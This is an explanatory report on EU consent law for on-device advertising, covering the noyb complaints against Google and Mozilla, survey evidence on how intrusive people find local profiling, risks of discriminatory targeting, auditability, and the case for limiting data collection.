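Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires consent to store information on a person's device, or to access information already there, unless doing so is necessary for certain purposes. The EDPB's *Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* (2023) explain the rule's scope. In the final version, the EDPB (2024) stresses that the rule protects the device as part of the user's private sphere and is not limited to cookies. Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* reports that the final text differs little from the draft, calls the interpretation very wide and warns of unintended consequences.

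Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive covers any information on the device, personal or not, whoever put it there, as JD Supra's *A cookie is not just a cookie* explains. Adding noise or encryption makes it harder to learn about a person, but it does not remove the need for consent, because the rule applies to access to the device.

It is less clear whether a company needs consent when nothing leaves the device. The guidelines cover certain kinds of local processing in which information is transferred off the device, according to Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines to Clarify Scope of EU Cookie Notice* (2023). One could reasonably argue that this excludes a browser that reads its own history and sends nothing. But storing information on the visitor's device is enough to trigger the rule, so it applies when a shop has the browser store "viewed tents", even if nothing is sent back.

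An advertising system that sends no data from the phone is also hard to run. Phones have to return updates for the model to learn from them, and someone has to report displays or clicks so that advertisers can be billed. Under the EDPB's reading, nearly every design in use or on trial would therefore need consent. EFDPO's *EDPB provides clarity on tracking techniques covered by the ePrivacy Directive* reports that the EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, named local processing among the techniques that must not become a way around consent.

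Google largely agreed. In its *Privacy-related compliance FAQs*, it told advertising companies that the consent rules do not distinguish between cookies and newer privacy technologies, and that every Privacy Sandbox tool involved accessing data on the device. Google hoped future rules would give credit for better privacy. Without such credit, a company that switches to a more private method must still show the same consent request and also loses accuracy.

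These answers may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending both laws. The package, called the Digital Omnibus, would narrow the definition of personal data.

### The complaints against Google and Mozilla

The Austrian campaign group noyb has challenged two private advertising systems before Austria's data protection authority. It filed the first complaint, against Google, on 13 June 2024 (Foo, 2024, *Alphabet hit with Austrian privacy complaint over alleged browser tracking*). Chrome had asked users whether they wanted to turn on an "ad privacy" feature. noyb says that this feature let Google track people within the browser and that users who agreed thought they were preventing tracking. "Consent has to be informed, transparent and fair to be legal," said noyb's founder, Max Schrems.

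Google replied that the complaint ignored the significant privacy protections built into the tools, according to PYMNTS's *Google Faces Privacy Complaint From Austrian Advocacy Group*. Chrome asked people in the EU for consent before it turned on Topics, so the dispute is about whether they understood what they were agreeing to. Google's reply does not address this, because a feature can be better than cookies and still have a misleading label.

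The second complaint, on 25 September 2024, concerned a Firefox feature for measuring ads, not choosing them. In the design described in Mozilla's *Privacy-Preserving Attribution*, Firefox would store a record of an ad on the device. If the person later bought something from the advertiser, Firefox would send an encrypted report to a separate service, which would combine it with many others and give the advertiser a noisy total.

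In *Firefox tracks you with "privacy preserving" feature* (2024), noyb accepted that the feature may be less invasive than unlimited tracking, but argued that "less invasive is still invasive". It objected that Mozilla had turned the feature on by default without informing users or asking for consent. A Mozilla developer had defended the default by saying that people could not make an informed decision about such a complicated system. noyb asked for an opt-in and the deletion of any data Mozilla had processed unlawfully.

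Mozilla said that the code had shipped in Firefox 128 but was not active and had not recorded or sent any user data, according to TechRadar's *Mozilla stands by its controversial privacy feature* (2024). It admitted that it should have consulted more people outside the company, and later removed the feature without ever activating it. If Mozilla's account is correct, there was probably no data to delete, and the complaint matters mainly for the principle. If the feature had run as designed, Firefox would have stored ad records on people's devices, which under the EDPB's reading requires consent no matter how well the reports were protected.

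The question still matters after the end of Privacy Sandbox. Mozilla's *Firefox Privacy Notice* (2025) says that Firefox uses on-device processing in some regions for the content and ads on its New Tab page.

### Do people find on-device profiling less intrusive?

The evidence suggests that people find keeping data at its source somewhat less intrusive than ordinary tracking, though the difference may be small to them. In online studies for *Using the Dual-Privacy Framework to Understand Consumers' Perceived Privacy Violations*, Jerath and Miller (2024) asked several thousand people in the US how strongly various advertising practices violated their privacy.

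The researchers distinguish two reasons to want privacy. Some people simply dislike others knowing things about them. People may also worry about what a company will do with the information, such as charging them more or showing them too many ads. The table shows how strong the researchers expected each concern to be.

| Practice | Dislike of being known | Worry about how the data is used |
|---|---|---|
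| Ordinary behavioural targeting | High | High |
| On-device profile, ads for the individual (Protected Audience) | Low | High |
| On-device profile, ads for a group (Topics) | Low | Medium |
| Ads matched only to the page | Low | Low |

Keeping data on the device made the practice seem only slightly less of a violation. People saw no significant difference between ads aimed at individuals and ads aimed at groups, although the table suggests they would prefer group ads. Ads matched only to the page seemed much less intrusive. Without tracking, people did not feel that untargeted ads violated their privacy any more than seeing no ads.

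A survey by Google employees had more favourable results. For *User Attitudes Towards Controls for Ad Interests Estimated On-device by the Browser*, Lachner, Cheng and Olsauskas-Warren (2023) questioned 2,552 Chrome users in the US and the UK in summer 2021. Participants imagined visiting an online shoe shop and then seeing a shoe ad on a news site. They saw the browser settings for three situations: all cookies allowed, third-party cookies blocked, and interests worked out on the device, with a button to remove any interest.

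When the browser worked out their interests locally, almost a third of participants were very or extremely confident that it protected them from being identified, compared with only 18% when all cookies were allowed. Local profiling gave people no more confidence than blocking third-party cookies did. But it gave them a stronger feeling of control than either cookie setting, probably in part because of the remove button.

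The two studies are compatible because they asked about different things. A person can believe that a browser hides their identity and still dislike being profiled. The Google survey showed everyone the situations in the same order, with the new design last, and Lachner and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced the answers. Jerath and Miller's results are better evidence of how intrusive people find the practice as a whole, though they measure opinions rather than what people would choose or pay for.

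Explaining the technology might help, but it could also backfire. Jerath and Miller cite a 2019 British survey by Worledge and Bamford in which 63% of people initially accepted the way online advertising worked, but only 36% did after a short explanation.

### What the ad can still do to people

Most methods for private advertising control who learns about a person, but not how the system uses that information to influence them. Suppose a model on a phone learns that the owner tends to click on loan ads late at night after visiting betting sites. The phone can then show a loan ad at that moment without sending the browsing history anywhere. The model is optimised for clicks, as it would be on a server, and the phone may hold more intimate data than the server did.

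Choosing ads on the phone can also distribute opportunities unequally. Suppose an engineering job ad competes with a shoe ad, and both advertisers bid the same amount per click. Based on past clicks, the model predicts a 1.9% chance that anyone will click the shoe ad, and a 2% chance for men and 1.8% for women that they will click the job ad. If each phone shows the ad with the higher score, every man sees the job ad and no woman does, even though no phone revealed its owner's sex. This is a realistic risk for designs such as PriCoRec, which uses age and gender on the phone to rank ads.

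Jerath and Miller quote the economist Alessandro Acquisti, who says the Topics tool may protect people's identities without changing how targeting works, so people can still receive offers that are bad for them.

The GDPR addresses some of these harms. The EDPB explains that the regulation's fairness principle forbids processing that is unjustifiably detrimental or unlawfully discriminatory. This applies to processing on a phone too, so a company could break the law with an unfair ad even if it never collected any data, though the violation would be hard to detect.

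### Can outsiders check who sees which ads?

When a company chooses ads on its own servers, its records show which ads went to whom, and a regulator can demand them. If phones choose the ads and keep the records, nobody has the complete set. Each phone may also adjust the model that chooses ads to suit its owner, so there may be no single model to examine.

The EDPS and AEPD point out that in federated learning, developers cannot compare one device's data with another's or inspect the training data as a whole, which makes errors and bias harder to find. They recommend monitoring the statistical make-up of the data on each device and correcting imbalances before training. But that requires the devices to report something about their data, which brings back some of the privacy risk.

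Local selection can help auditors, because a researcher may be able to copy a model from the phone and test it with invented profiles. This is rarely possible with a model on a company's server. Whether it is possible on a phone depends on the design, and Google's On-Device Personalization, for example, let companies keep their code secret.

Volunteers can also share the ads they see through a browser extension, as participants in the Australian Ad Observatory did. This works whether the ad was chosen on the user's device or on a server, but the volunteers may not be typical users.

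Private measurement could fill part of the gap. Phones that showed a job ad could report their owner's sex through secure aggregation, with noise added to the totals. At an epsilon of 1, each total would typically be off by one or two people, so a split of 6,000 men and 4,000 women would be obvious. However, someone would have to require companies to build such reports. The reports would also work only for characteristics that phones record, and phones have no reliable label for people who are vulnerable to a gambling ad.

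### The case for limiting collection first

On-device processing may still remove the largest harms. A single breach of a central store of browsing histories can expose millions of people. Federated learning has no such store, so a breach is very unlikely to affect all the training data, as EDPS and AEPD note. They add that companies can control access to data better and so prevent others from unlawfully reusing it for new purposes.

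Resale is a problem in the current system. According to the FTC, the data broker Mobilewalla kept location data from ad auctions it had lost. If phones did not send that data to bidders, brokers could not collect it this way. Authorities would also find the data harder to get, because they can demand from a company only what it holds. To get the same information from phones, they would have to search them one by one or compel the company to change its software.

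The harms from breach, resale and state access are also harder to undo than bad targeting. A company can't recall a leaked browsing history the way it can correct a model that excludes women from job ads. This is a strong reason to limit collection, even if doing so does nothing about manipulation or discrimination. It is harder to establish whether these are the largest harms, since outsiders can rarely see how much damage targeting does.

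The argument also holds only if the old data collection stops. In the AdFL trial, browsers trained a model locally, but the winning ads still arrived with tracking scripts. noyb made the same objection to Mozilla's feature, which it expected to add to cookie tracking rather than replace it. If a company adds on-device profiling to a system that still collects everything, a breach or a government request exposes as much data as before.
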